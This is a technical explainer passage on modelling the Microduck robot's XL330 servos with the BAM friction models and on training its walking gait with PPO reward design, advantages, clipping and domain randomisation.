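Here $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ is the actual angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pulls, and the second term stops it from swinging past. Suppose $k_p$ is 5 N·m per radian and the joint is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) off target. The ideal servo immediately delivers 1.5 N·m, two and a half times what an XL330 can produce at a standstill. Unless the developer adds a limit, it would deliver the same torque on a nearly empty battery, and speed would change the torque only through the damping term.

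A real servo has limited voltage and gets weaker as it speeds up. Friction in its gears also holds the joint still when the motor pulls only slightly harder than the load. A policy trained on ideal servos can learn to make tiny corrections that do nothing on the real robot, or to prevent a fall with a kick that the real motors can't produce. Singh and Makhabel included the XL330's limits in their simulation and found that the servos are too weak for Microduck to jump, although with ideal servos their simulated duck could presumably have learned to.

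### From a target angle to a torque

*Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind BAM. The model has one part for the motor and another for friction.

The motor part starts with the servo's own controller, which compares the target angle $\theta^d$ with the measured angle $\theta$ and chooses a voltage:

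$$U = \text{clip}\big(\text{PID}(\theta, \dot\theta, \theta^d),\ [-U_{max}, U_{max}]\big)$$

PID is a standard method for turning an error into a correction. In its simplest form, it multiplies the error by a number called the gain to get the voltage. The clip function limits that voltage to what the battery can supply, so if PID computes 12 volts and the battery supplies 7.4, the motor gets 7.4.

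The voltage then produces a torque:

$$\tau_m = \frac{k_t}{R}\,U - \frac{k_t^2}{R}\,\dot\theta$$

$R$ is the electrical resistance of the motor's winding, and $k_t$ is the torque per amp of current, measured after the gears. The second term accounts for the *back-voltage* $k_t\dot\theta$ that the motor generates as it spins. This voltage opposes the battery, so less current flows and the torque drops.

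For the XL330, Singh and Makhabel use $k_t$ = 0.366 N·m per amp and $R$ = 2.81 ohms. At a standstill on 7.4 volts, these values give a maximum torque of 0.96 N·m before friction. If the joint turns at 5 radians per second (about 48 rpm), the back-voltage is 1.8 volts and the maximum torque falls by a quarter, to 0.73 N·m.

The motor model also includes the battery. The supply voltage drops by 0.1 volts for each amp the motors draw, down to a minimum of 6.0 volts. It reaches that minimum at 14 amps, for instance when each of the 14 joints draws one amp, and the peak torque is then 19% lower. So a hard push with the left knee slightly weakens the right ankle, which can't happen with ideal servos.

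The gain matters as much as the limits. BAM's code lists three constants for the XL330's controller: 4,096 position counts per turn, a gain divisor of 256, and a ceiling of 885 for the signal that sets the voltage. If the servo combines these in the usual way, the gain setting of 200 that Singh and Makhabel used gives about 4.3 volts per radian. At that gain, the servo acts like a soft spring. A joint holding up a load of 0.15 N·m would sag about 15 degrees below its target, so the policy has to learn to set targets beyond the intended angle.

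At this gain, the servo applies its full voltage to a stationary joint only when the joint is at least 100 degrees from its target. This is somewhat at odds with Singh and Makhabel's statement that the servos work near their torque limit during normal walking. In a gentle walk, friction may well be a bigger problem than the voltage limit.

### Friction as a budget

Textbooks usually write friction as a torque that opposes the motion:

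$$\tau_f = -K_v\dot\theta - \text{sign}(\dot\theta)\,K_c$$

$K_c$ is *Coulomb* friction, a constant amount that the motor must overcome to get the joint moving. $K_v$ sets the *viscous* friction, which grows with speed, like the resistance of a spoon in honey. The formula fails when the joint is still, because $\dot\theta$ is then zero and so is the friction, so nothing holds the joint in place. The friction also jumps from one value to the opposite one whenever the joint changes direction, which is unrealistic and hard to simulate.

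Duclusaud and colleagues instead assume that friction in the gears can supply any resisting torque up to a maximum, $\tau_f^m$. Friction between a heavy box and the floor works the same way. If someone pushes the box gently, friction balances the push and the box stays still. If they push harder than the maximum friction, the box slides.

The simulator first works out how much friction it would take to bring the joint to a stop by the end of the current time step, $\Delta t$. The joint obeys

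$$\tau_m + \tau_e + \tau_f = J\ddot\theta$$

where $\tau_e$ is the external torque, such as the pull of gravity, and $J$ is the inertia. Setting the speed at the next step to zero gives the stopping torque:

$$\tau_f^{stop} = -\tau_m - \tau_e - \frac{J\,\dot\theta}{\Delta t}$$

The friction that actually acts is this torque, clipped to the budget:

$$\tau_f = \text{clip}\big(\tau_f^{stop},\ [-\tau_f^m, \tau_f^m]\big)$$

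If the friction budget is at least as large as the stopping torque, the joint stops or stays still. Otherwise, friction applies its full budget and the joint moves more slowly than it would without friction.

The inertia $J$ includes a contribution from the motor's rotor, which the gears multiply by the square of the gear ratio. Singh and Makhabel use 0.00181 kg·m² for this contribution after gearing. A 0.72 kg weight, nearly the mass of the whole duck, would add the same inertia if mounted 5 cm from the joint.

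### Six ways to set the budget

Everything now depends on the size of the budget. Duclusaud and colleagues compare six formulas for it, M1 to M6. M1 uses the two familiar effects:

$$\text{M1:}\quad \tau_f^m = K_v|\dot\theta| + K_c$$

Popular simulators, including MuJoCo, use this model by default.

M2 adds the *Stribeck effect*. Surfaces that rest against each other settle into each other's tiny bumps, so it takes more torque to start a joint than to keep it moving. The extra friction $K_c^s$ fades away as the joint speeds up:

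$$\text{M2:}\quad \tau_f^m = K_v|\dot\theta| + K_c + e^{-|\dot\theta/v_s|^{\alpha}}\,K_c^s$$

The speed $v_s$ sets how quickly this happens, and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve.

M3 leaves out the Stribeck effect and makes friction depend on the load. Gear teeth have to slide over each other, and this gets harder when the motor and the load press them together:

$$\text{M3:}\quad \tau_f^m = K_c + K_l\,|\tau_m - \tau_e| + K_v|\dot\theta|$$

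When the motor lifts a weight, $\tau_m$ and $\tau_e$ have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds their sizes. This is correct because both torques load the gear teeth.

The researchers observed this effect by setting a motor torque and moving a pendulum by hand to find the highest and lowest positions where it stayed still. If friction were constant, the gap between the load torques at these two positions would be the same for every motor torque. On the two servos whose results they plotted, the gap widened as the torques grew.

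M4 combines M2 and M3 and adds a load-dependent friction that fades with speed. M5 gives the motor and the load separate coefficients, so $K_l|\tau_m - \tau_e|$ becomes $|K_m\tau_m - K_e\tau_e|$, because some gears transmit torque much better in one direction than the other. The extreme case is a worm screw, which a motor can turn easily but a load can't turn back. M6 adds a term that grows with the square of the torque, an effect known from *harmonic drives*, compact gears with a flexible toothed ring.

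| Model | Effects | Friction parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Coulomb and viscous | 2 |
| M2 | M1 plus Stribeck | 5 |
| M3 | M1 plus load | 3 |
| M4 | Stribeck and load together | 7 |
| M5 | M4 with separate coefficients for motor and load | 9 |
| M6 | M5 plus a quadratic term | 11 |

### One step for one joint

The choice of formula can decide whether a joint moves at all. This example uses the motor constants above and invented values for everything else. A joint at rest has to lift a 0.3 kg weight on a horizontal arm about 5 cm long, so gravity exerts a torque of −0.15 N·m on it. The target is 0.36 radians (21 degrees) higher. $K_c$ is 0.015 N·m, $K_l$ is 0.12, and one time step lasts 5 milliseconds.

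1. The controller multiplies the error by the gain and applies 4.26 × 0.36 = 1.53 volts.
2. The joint isn't moving, so there is no back-voltage. The motor torque is 0.366 × 1.53 / 2.81 = 0.20 N·m.
3. Motor and gravity together leave 0.05 N·m upwards. Friction would need to supply −0.05 N·m to keep the joint still.
4. Under M1, the budget is 0.015 N·m. Friction uses all of it, 0.035 N·m is left over, and the joint starts to rise.
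5. Under M3, the budget is 0.015 + 0.12 × (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.057 N·m. This is more than 0.05, so the joint stays stuck.

In the M1 simulation, the arm would end up roughly 4 degrees higher. In the M3 simulation, nothing happens.

The same sums show how far the policy can shift its target without moving the joint. With M1, the arm stays put for any motor torque between 0.135 and 0.165 N·m, which corresponds to a range of about 3 degrees in the target angle. With M3, the limits are 0.104 and 0.208 N·m, or almost 11 degrees. A policy trained with M1 would learn to balance with small adjustments, many of which would disappear into the gears of an M3 robot. (The friction can also help, because it holds up the load when the motor is pulling too weakly.)

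The value of 0.12 for $K_l$ is at least a reasonable guess. With this value, a motor on 6 volts can lift a load of at most 0.60 N·m, exactly the XL330's rated stall torque. With constant friction alone, the limit would be 0.77 N·m. But manufacturers don't all measure stall torque in the same way, so this is only a rough check.

These formulas need an approximation to work in a full physics engine. MuJoCo calculates friction and the external torques together, so $\tau_e$ isn't available yet when the program has to set the budget. Duclusaud and colleagues use the value from the previous step instead. They argue that this is accurate enough because the simulator treats contacts as slightly soft, so the external torque doesn't change abruptly. The approximation is probably least accurate when a foot hits the floor.

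### Finding the numbers on a pendulum

No data sheet lists $K_l$ or $v_s$. To find them, the researchers bolt a servo to a bench, attach an arm with a weight at the end, and record how it moves. A pendulum is convenient because the load at every angle is known to be $mgl\sin\theta$, for a mass $m$ on an arm of length $l$.

The servo performs four movements that bring out different kinds of friction. It swings back and forth faster and faster. It makes large, slow swings with small, quick ones on top. It raises the weight and slowly lowers it, and the arm often sticks for a while on the way down before the weight drags it loose. Finally, it lifts the weight and lets go. The researchers repeat these movements with different weights, arm lengths and gains, making about 100 six-second recordings for each servo.

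A search program then looks for the parameters that make a simulated pendulum follow the recordings most closely. It starts from guesses, simulates the recorded movements with each one, measures the average difference in angle, and uses the best guesses to make new ones. The search covers $k_t$, $R$ and the rotor's inertia as well as the friction parameters. It took about 4,000 rounds and under five minutes, and three repetitions led to the same parameters. The researchers used three quarters of the recordings for the search and kept the rest to test the result.

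They tested two Dynamixel servos with ordinary gears, both larger than the XL330, and two industrial eRob80 servos with harmonic drives. They did not test the XL330 itself.

| Servo | Gears | Best model on the bench | Error compared with M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX-64 | Ordinary | M5 | 2.93 times smaller |
| MX-106 | Ordinary | M5 | 2.02 times smaller |
| eRob80:100 | Harmonic drive | M6 | 2.34 times smaller |
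| eRob80:50 | Harmonic drive | No clear gain beyond M3 | 1.51 times smaller |

A pendulum with one servo is an easy test, so the researchers also built two arms with two joints each, one with Dynamixel servos and one with eRob80s. The arms traced circles, squares and zigzags while MuJoCo simulated the same movements. On the Dynamixel arm, M4 was the most accurate, with less than half of M1's error on every path at both high and low gains. M5 had been the most accurate on the bench but did no better than M4 here. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that M5's two extra parameters had partly captured quirks of the bench recordings. On the eRob80 arm, M6 was the most accurate, also with less than half of M1's error.

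Better friction models make simulated arms move more like real ones. But Duclusaud and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave it to future work to show that the models improve sim-to-real transfer.

Chuang and colleagues have since provided some evidence by using BAM for a robot hand with 16 small Dynamixel servos of another type, the XC330. They recorded one servo on their own pendulum bench and used its parameters for all 16 joints. Without further training, a policy trained in simulation then moved objects with the real hand to within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of a requested position in 95.2% of attempts. This shows that BAM is good enough for a demanding task with servos of this kind, but it's unclear how much BAM contributed because the researchers also measured the system's delays and varied many properties of the simulation during training.

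### What is known about Microduck's servo

BAM's *Identified actuators* includes the XL330, with its parameters, a model and the raw recordings, and the project's instructions use this servo as their example. BAM's *Data Acquisition* describes recording the four movements at five gains for each combination of weight and arm, which makes 240 recordings, or 24 minutes of motion. In one set-up, the servo swings a 0.567 kg weight on a 17 cm arm, which takes about 0.95 N·m to hold horizontal. The motor could deliver no more than that even without friction, so the recordings cover the servo's whole range.

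The paper compares the errors of the six models on its four servos, but the project's documentation doesn't do this for the XL330. Anyone can calculate those errors from the recordings with BAM's software. Until someone publishes the result, the best guess is that the XL330 behaves like the paper's two Dynamixel servos and that M4 or M5 suits it best.

BAM's *Fitting* shows a sample file labelled "xl330", but its parameters are unrealistic for the XL330. Its $k_t$ of 2.21 and $R$ of 2.03 would give a stall torque of about 8 N·m at 7.5 volts, more than ten times what the servo can produce. The file is presumably there to illustrate the format.

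Singh and Makhabel's constants are far more realistic, but they don't fit everything either. On 6 volts, they imply a top speed of about 157 rpm without friction, while the specifications in the same paper list 76 rpm. The friction they describe, a constant of roughly 0.015 N·m, is much too small to explain the difference. They also don't mention any friction that depends on load, which is the effect that made the joint stick in the example above. (They call BAM the "Battery Actuator Model" as well, which is a mistake.)

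BAM's equations don't include temperature. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a winding that has warmed up by 40 degrees gives around 14% less torque at the same voltage. After half an hour of walking, a Microduck's servos may be noticeably weaker than the one tested on the bench. The model also leaves out sideways forces on the shaft and how surfaces stick more firmly the longer they rest together. Backlash and delays have to be modelled separately.

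### Training a network to imitate the motor

A developer can record how a motor behaves and train a neural network to predict it, instead of writing equations. Hwangbo and colleagues introduced these *actuator networks* in 2019 for a four-legged robot. The networks have been slow to spread to other kinds of robots, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026). That paper applies them to artificial muscles that pull on tendons, where the friction changes with the robot's pose and good equations would be very hard to write.

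*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic strikers to knock a ball into a goal. Motors under the board move each striker on a gantry, a frame with two directions of movement. The researchers recorded 12.5 minutes of motion and trained a small network to predict the striker's next velocity from the previous ten time steps. Its typical error was 0.013 m/s, while the policies could command up to 0.4 m/s in each direction.

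Policies trained with ideal controllers failed immediately on the real machine, even though the researchers had randomly varied the simulation during training to make the policies more robust. Policies trained with the network worked without any random variation. This is good evidence that, as Microduck's makers believe, an accurate motor model can matter more than anything else in the simulation. But the experiment compared the network only with ideal controllers, so it doesn't show that a network beats equations like BAM's. Duclusaud and colleagues had already made the same point about the original actuator network.

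The network's big advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what is wrong with the motor. Because it receives ten time steps of history, it also learned the delays in the KlaskTron system, which BAM's equations don't include. But it can only imitate what is in its recordings. To model a servo on a weak battery, a developer needs recordings made on a weak battery, whereas in BAM they only have to change $U_{max}$.

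KlaskTron's network also wouldn't work on Microduck without changes. It predicts velocity directly, which is fine for a striker whose load is nearly always the same. But the same command moves Microduck's knee quickly when the foot is in the air and slowly when the leg is carrying the body. The network would have to predict torque instead and let the physics engine calculate the movement, but cheap servos have no sensor that measures torque. *NeuralActuator* (2026), from MIT and Amazon Robotics, avoids the need for torque measurements on low-cost servos by training a network to find the torque-like input that would make a simulator reproduce the recorded movements.

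BAM solves this problem with the pendulum, since the torque from a known weight is easy to calculate. It also has few numbers to find. Even M6 has only 14, including the motor's constants, while KlaskTron's small network has over 8,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. Each of BAM's numbers has a physical meaning, so a developer who suspects that an old servo has become stiffer can raise its friction without changing the rest of the model.

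## How a walking gait is trained

Pollen's basic walking task, Mjlab-Velocity-Flat-MicroDuck, trains a policy to walk at a commanded velocity on a flat floor. The policy starts with random weights. After one or two hours of training on a fast graphics card, the simulated ducks walk steadily, though not always at the commanded speed.

### What the policy receives

These are the 61 numbers of an observation:

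| Count | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How fast the body is rotating, about three axes | 0, 0, 0 when it isn't rotating |
| 3 | The direction of gravity, relative to the body | 0, 0, −1 when upright |
| 14 | Joint angles | |
| 14 | Joint speeds | |
| 14 | The previous action | |
| 3 | Velocity command: forwards, sideways, turning | 0.3, 0, 0 for a slow walk ahead |
| 4 | Head command | |
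| 6 | Body-pose command | |

Hugging Face's developer notes list the 42 joint numbers as one group. The split into angles, speeds and previous action follows mjlab's standard velocity task, as Zakka and colleagues describe it.

The gravity numbers show how far the duck is leaning. If it tips forwards by 10 degrees, they change from (0, 0, −1) to about (0.17, 0, −0.98). They stay the same when the duck turns on the spot, and the observation includes no compass reading. The rotation rate lets the policy counter an unwanted turn while it is happening, but small errors add up. If the duck slowly veers to the left, the person with the controller has to steer it back.

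The observation doesn't include speed over the ground, so the policy has to learn which movements produce 0.3 m/s in the simulator. On the real robot, it makes the same movements but can't measure the resulting speed. If the feet slip on a polished floor, the duck will walk too slowly.

Older Microduck policies received only 51 numbers, because their command contained only the three velocities. The ten extra numbers let every skill use the same format, and many policies ignore some of them. RemiFabre's *rough-walk-g* describes a walking policy for uneven ground that uses the four head numbers as offsets for the head joints and always receives zeros for the body pose.

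During training, the program keeps changing the command at random so that one policy learns to walk at any speed in the range. RemiFabre trained a policy on forward speeds from −0.4 to 0.4 m/s, sideways speeds up to 0.3 m/s and turning rates up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. A random draw almost never produces a command of exactly zero, but the robot receives that command whenever its owner lets go of the joystick. In *microduck running*, HannesVonEssen therefore gave 3% of the simulated ducks a command to stand still.

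The 61 numbers also differ widely in size. A joint can turn at several radians per second, while a gravity number never goes beyond 1. Neural networks learn better from inputs of similar size, so the program tracks the average and typical spread of each number, subtracts the average and divides by the spread. If a joint's speed averages 0 with a spread of 2, a reading of 3 becomes 1.5. The robot has to do the same conversion with the same values. Seeed Studio's *Train and Run Official Microduck Motions* therefore tells developers to use Pollen's export script, which builds the conversion into the ONNX file.

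### From 14 numbers to 14 joint targets

The policy's outputs are offsets from a *home pose*, a fixed standing position with one angle per joint:

$$q^* = q_{\text{home}} + 1.0 \times a$$

Here $a$ is the action and $q^*$ is the list of target angles for the servos. The factor of 1.0 means one unit of output moves the target by one radian. If a knee's home angle is 0.6 radians and the policy returns −0.2 for it, the servo receives a target of 0.4 radians.

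If the policy outputs only zeros, the duck takes up its home pose. This helps at the start of training, because a network with random weights usually outputs small numbers, so the duck begins near a sensible posture. mjlab can also measure the offset from the joint's current angle. A zero would then leave the joint where it is, but a small constant error would make it creep further and further. With a fixed home pose, the same error only shifts the joint slightly.

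The network that maps inputs to outputs is small. mjlab's *Training with RSL-RL* gives a typical configuration, for the Unitree G1 humanoid, with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. With Microduck's 61 inputs and 14 outputs, this network would have about 198,000 weights. The official Microduck policies average roughly 170,000, so their layers are probably similar.

### The reward for walking

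A walking reward usually combines bonuses for following the command with penalties for moving badly. The terms below come from mjlab's standard velocity task. Microduck's task runs on the same framework and follows the same naming pattern, so it probably shares most of these terms, though their weights may differ.

The main bonus depends on the gap between the commanded velocity and the actual one. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for another walking-robot framework, gives the usual form:

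$$r_{\text{speed}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|v_{\text{command}} - v|^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The bonus is 1 when the duck moves exactly as commanded, and the bonus decreases smoothly towards 0 as the error grows. A larger $\sigma$ makes it decrease more slowly, and the default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* is 0.25. A second bonus of the same form covers turning.

The penalties in mjlab's task discourage rotating the body too fast, building up too much angular momentum, moving joints past their limits, changing the action abruptly, and letting the feet slip. The penalty for abrupt changes adds up the squared difference between each joint's new action and its previous one. Because the differences are squared, one jump of 0.4 adds four times as much penalty as four steps of 0.1.

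Developers can add further penalties for wasteful movement. mjlab's *Rewards* lists ready-made functions that penalize torque and mechanical power. The power penalty counts only the energy the motors put in, so it doesn't shrink when the duck's own weight drives a motor backwards.

In this example, four ducks receive a command to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s, with $\sigma$ = 0.25. The weights are 1.5 for speed, 0.75 for turning and −0.1 for abrupt changes. They come from yumamatsumura, a developer who has documented the reward settings in Unitree's training framework. All four ducks keep a straight course, so they earn the full turning bonus. The penalties use invented values for how far ten leg targets jump between steps: 0.1 radians at half speed, 0.2 at full speed and 0.6 for the jerky duck.

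| Duck | Speed bonus | Turning bonus | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1.5 × 0.37 = 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Walks smoothly at 0.25 m/s | 1.5 × 0.78 = 1.17 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 1.91 |
| Walks smoothly at 0.5 m/s | 1.5 × 1 = 1.50 | 0.75 | −0.04 | 2.21 |
| Walks jerkily at 0.5 m/s | 1.5 × 1 = 1.50 | 0.75 | −0.36 | 1.89 |

The duck at half speed earns much more reward than the one that stands still, so training will favour the first steps even if they are slow. The half-speed duck also earns slightly more than the one that reaches the right speed by jerking its legs.

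But a robot walking at half the commanded speed already earns 78% of the speed bonus, so it has less to gain by going faster. Something like this may have happened in *Microduck flat-walking PPO*, a personal training run by a developer outside Pollen. It reports that the finished policy averaged 0.26 m/s in simulation when told to walk at 0.5 m/s, and never fell in ten short tests. With the reward above, that policy would have earned about 79% of the speed bonus. Another possible explanation is that 0.5 m/s was outside the range of commands used in training. RemiFabre's policy, for example, trained only on commands up to 0.4 m/s.

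A tolerance that suits a large robot is probably too generous for one this slow. With that tolerance, a duck commanded to walk at 0.1 m/s would get 96% of the speed bonus for standing still. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the reward stricter: with $\sigma$ = 0.04 and a command of 0.4 m/s, standing still earns 2% of the bonus and half speed earns 37%. If $\sigma$ is too small, though, the reward becomes useless early in training. At $\sigma$ = 0.01, a duck that reaches 0.1 m/s of the commanded 0.4 earns about a hundredth of a percent, which is practically the same as for standing still, so the reward gives the training program practically no evidence that the clumsy steps were an improvement.

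Because the reward is a sum, a policy can also score well while doing badly on one term. RemiFabre's policy turns at only 0.29 radians per second when told to turn at 1.0.

Falling doesn't need its own penalty, because it ends the episode and the duck loses the rewards it would have earned later. This works only if an ordinary step earns a positive total reward. If the penalties outweighed the bonuses, falling over as soon as possible would score highest. LeggedGym-Ex prevents this by replacing any negative total with zero, unless the developer turns that off. mjlab lets developers add a bonus for staying up and a penalty for failing.

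By default, mjlab multiplies the reward by the length of a step, a fiftieth of a second here, so the totals in the table are points per second. This scaling lets developers run a policy at a different rate without changing the weights. The policy in *Microduck flat-walking PPO* earned 0.148 points per step, or 7.4 per second if Microduck's task keeps this default. The example above allows at most 2.25 per second, so Microduck's task must use larger weights for its bonuses or have more of them.

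None of these terms specifies how often the duck should step or how high it should lift its feet. Zakka and colleagues report that a natural running gait emerged on the G1 from the standard reward, both in simulation and on the real robot.

Some tasks need even less guidance. *RSL-RL* (2025) presents the learning library that mjlab uses. The library includes a curiosity bonus, which rewards a robot for reaching unfamiliar situations. The paper cites an experiment in which a robot learned to open a door while balancing on two legs, with only a yes-or-no reward for the task itself. Curiosity is less important for walking, because the reward gives feedback at every step.

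### Collecting experience

An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses these rewards to improve the weights. OpenAI introduced it in 2017. In 2021, a four-legged robot learned to walk in minutes through PPO training on thousands of simulated robots at once, and this approach then spread. PPO is still the usual choice for walking robots, and mjlab runs it through the RSL-RL library.

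PPO works in rounds called iterations. In each one, all the simulated ducks practise briefly with the same policy. The settings below are from mjlab's example for the G1, and Microduck's may differ. Each duck makes 24 decisions in just under half a second. With 4,096 ducks, one iteration produces 98,304 decisions, or about 33 minutes of experience.

During practice, the policy's output for each joint is the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the action from that curve. It records the observation, the action, how likely that action was, and the reward. The ducks are at different points in their stride and have different commands, so even half a second of practice contains many different situations. A single duck would have to walk for 33 minutes to make as many decisions, and its experience would be more repetitive.

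### Estimating advantages

The program now has to work out which actions were good. PPO does this by comparing the reward that follows an action with the reward expected in that situation. The comparison is needed because a duck with an easy command earns a lot whatever it does.

A second neural network, the *critic*, estimates the expected return from an observation. In the G1 configuration, it has the same layers as the policy. In the first section's example of a duck tipping forwards, copy A fell and got a return of 22, while copy B put a foot forward and got 99. If both outcomes are equally common, a good critic would estimate about 60 for the tipped position.

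After every step, the program compares the critic's old estimate with an updated one:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the observation at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse the step went than expected. Suppose copy B starts in a position where the critic's estimate is 60, moves its foot, earns 1 point, and reaches a position where the estimate is 70. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\delta_t$ is 1 + 0.99 × 70 − 60 = 10.3.

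One step is often too early to judge an action, so the *advantage* also includes the surprises that follow, with less and less weight:

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, each surprise counts about 6% less than the one before. If the critic's estimate for copy B rises to 80, 90 and 97 over the next three steps and then levels off, the four surprises are 10.3, 10.2, 10.1 and 7.0, and the advantage is about 35. Copy A's estimates fall, so its advantage is negative.

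With $\lambda$ set to 0, the estimate would include only the first surprise and depend entirely on the critic, which is often wrong early in training. Setting it to 1 would include everything that happened afterwards, including a lot of luck unrelated to the action.

The critic also makes half-second practice periods possible. A duck that plants its foot badly may not hit the floor until after the 24 steps end. But if it is leaning badly when they end, the critic's estimate has already dropped, so the bad foot placement still gets a negative advantage.

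When an episode ends because time has run out and the duck is still walking, the program adds the critic's estimate of the reward the duck would have earned by continuing. It adds nothing after a fall. Without this distinction, PPO would treat the end of a successful walk as if the duck had fallen.

### The clipped update

Next, PPO changes the policy's weights to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For each recorded action it computes the ratio

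$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the likelihood of the action under the policy that collected the data, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is its likelihood under the changed policy. At the beginning of an update, every ratio is 1. A ratio of 1.1 means that the action has become 10% more likely. The update then tries to increase the average of

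$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\, A\big)$$

over all the recorded actions. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Implementations usually rescale the advantages first, so suppose that copy B's action now has an advantage of +2 and copy A's has −2.

| Ratio | Score for the good action (+2) | Score for the bad action (−2) |
|---|---|---|
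| 0.7 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

For the good action, the score rises until the action is 20% more likely, then stays flat. For the bad action, the score stops improving once the action is 20% less likely. The clip therefore limits how much PPO can improve the score using one batch of data. If an update accidentally makes the bad action more likely, however, the score keeps falling as the ratio grows, reaching −3.0 at a ratio of 1.5.

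These steps change the target joint angles very little. Suppose that for this observation, the policy's bell curve for one ankle is centred at 0.10 radians with a spread of 0.20, and that copy B drew 0.30. If the update moves the centre to 0.12, that action becomes about 10% more likely. If it moves the centre to 0.14, the increase reaches the 20% limit, and the ankle's average target has moved by 0.04 radians, or a little over 2 degrees. The ratio covers all 14 joints together, so if several of them change, even smaller changes in each can reach the limit.

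PPO needs this limit because it reuses the same data. In the G1 settings, it splits the 98,304 decisions into four parts and goes through them five times, which makes 20 small updates per iteration. Without the clip, the later updates could push the policy far from the behaviour that produced the data. The recorded advantages would no longer apply, and a duck that could walk might become unable to stand. The next batch of data would then consist mostly of falls.

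The clip can't prevent every large change, because an update that improves one action also affects the policy's response to other observations. The program therefore also measures how much the policy has changed overall, and makes the next updates smaller if it has changed too much or larger if it has hardly changed. A small bonus for randomness keeps the bell curves from narrowing too early, because training can't find better actions if the policy always does the same thing.

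The same updates train the critic to predict returns more accurately. Then the program throws the data away, and the ducks practise for another half second with the new policy. After training, the robot no longer needs the critic or the random noise, and it uses the centre of each bell curve.

### How long it takes and how much practice it contains

Duck Together's run of 6,000 iterations took 1 hour and 59 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 5090, or about 1.2 seconds per iteration. A shorter run can be enough for a steady walk. *Microduck flat-walking PPO* and neil-jo's *walk* both used 4,000 iterations with 4,096 ducks, which would take about 80 minutes at Duck Together's pace. Training a usable gait therefore takes one to two hours on a card of this class.

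The amount of simulated experience follows from four numbers:

$$\frac{4{,}096 \text{ ducks} \times 24 \text{ steps} \times 6{,}000 \text{ iterations}}{50 \text{ steps per second}} \approx 11.8 \text{ million seconds}$$

This is 137 days of continuous practice, or 590 million decisions, nearly eight times the 75 million that *nanoG1* needed for its humanoid. Training ran about 1,650 times faster than real time.

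The 24 steps per iteration is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from mjlab's G1 example, and Microduck's configuration may use a different number. Each step per iteration adds 5.7 days of practice to the run, so 48 steps would give nine months, 64 would give one year and 128 would give two.

According to a press report, *A two pound robot duck ran 4,096 parallel practice sessions* (Rojas, 2026), a virtual run "compressed years of practice into hours". That is almost certainly too high for a two-hour run like Duck Together's. We can check this without relying on the number of steps. Al-Hafez and colleagues measured 244,000 decisions per second for mjlab with 4,096 robots. Even if Duck Together's computer had kept up that speed for all 119 minutes, the run would have contained only 1.1 years of experience.

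Rojas was writing about a different run, though, in which engineers used Nvidia's Isaac Sim and another graphics card to adapt an existing walking policy to ramps and obstacles. Rojas doesn't specify how long this took, but quotes a top speed for Isaac Sim of 1,000 times real time, at which two years of practice would take 17.5 hours. Nvidia also lists 135,000 frames per second for training a humanoid in Isaac Lab, its robot-learning framework. If each frame is one decision lasting a fiftieth of a second, two years would take about six and a half hours. A longer run could therefore fit years of practice into hours, but nothing in the article shows that the duck needed that much.

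The claim also depends on how you count a year of practice. The 137 days contain about 3,300 hours of continuous walking, falling and starting again. A real Microduck that practised for one battery charge a day would need nine years to practise for that many hours.

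## Preparing a policy for errors in the simulation

The policy trains in a slightly inaccurate simulator, and PPO can't distinguish a good walk from one that exploits an error in the physics. After hundreds of millions of decisions, a policy tends to depend on the errors that help it, so it usually does worse on the real robot than in the simulator. Errors that make a movement fail do less damage, because the policy learns to avoid that movement.

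A policy that works in simulation can fail completely on the real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained in one exact simulation, where it averaged 2.6 m/s and stayed upright about as reliably as the project's other policies. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately. The failure can also be more subtle. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that its policy held the ankles of a Unitree G1 humanoid too stiffly. This was harmless in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle, so the team added random bumps to the simulated ground.

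*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes two ways to deal with the gap between simulation and reality. Developers can make the simulator more accurate, as Microduck's motor model does, or make the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors. *Domain randomisation* takes the second approach by varying the physics during training.

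### Training on many slightly different ducks

Let $\xi$ be a list of physical parameters, such as the battery voltage, the friction of the floor and the delay of the motors. Ordinary training fixes them at one set of values, $\xi_0$, and looks for the policy weights $\theta$ with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \theta,\ \xi_0\,\big]$$

Domain randomisation draws the parameters from a distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximises the average over all of them:

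$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \theta,\ \xi\,\big]\ \Big]$$

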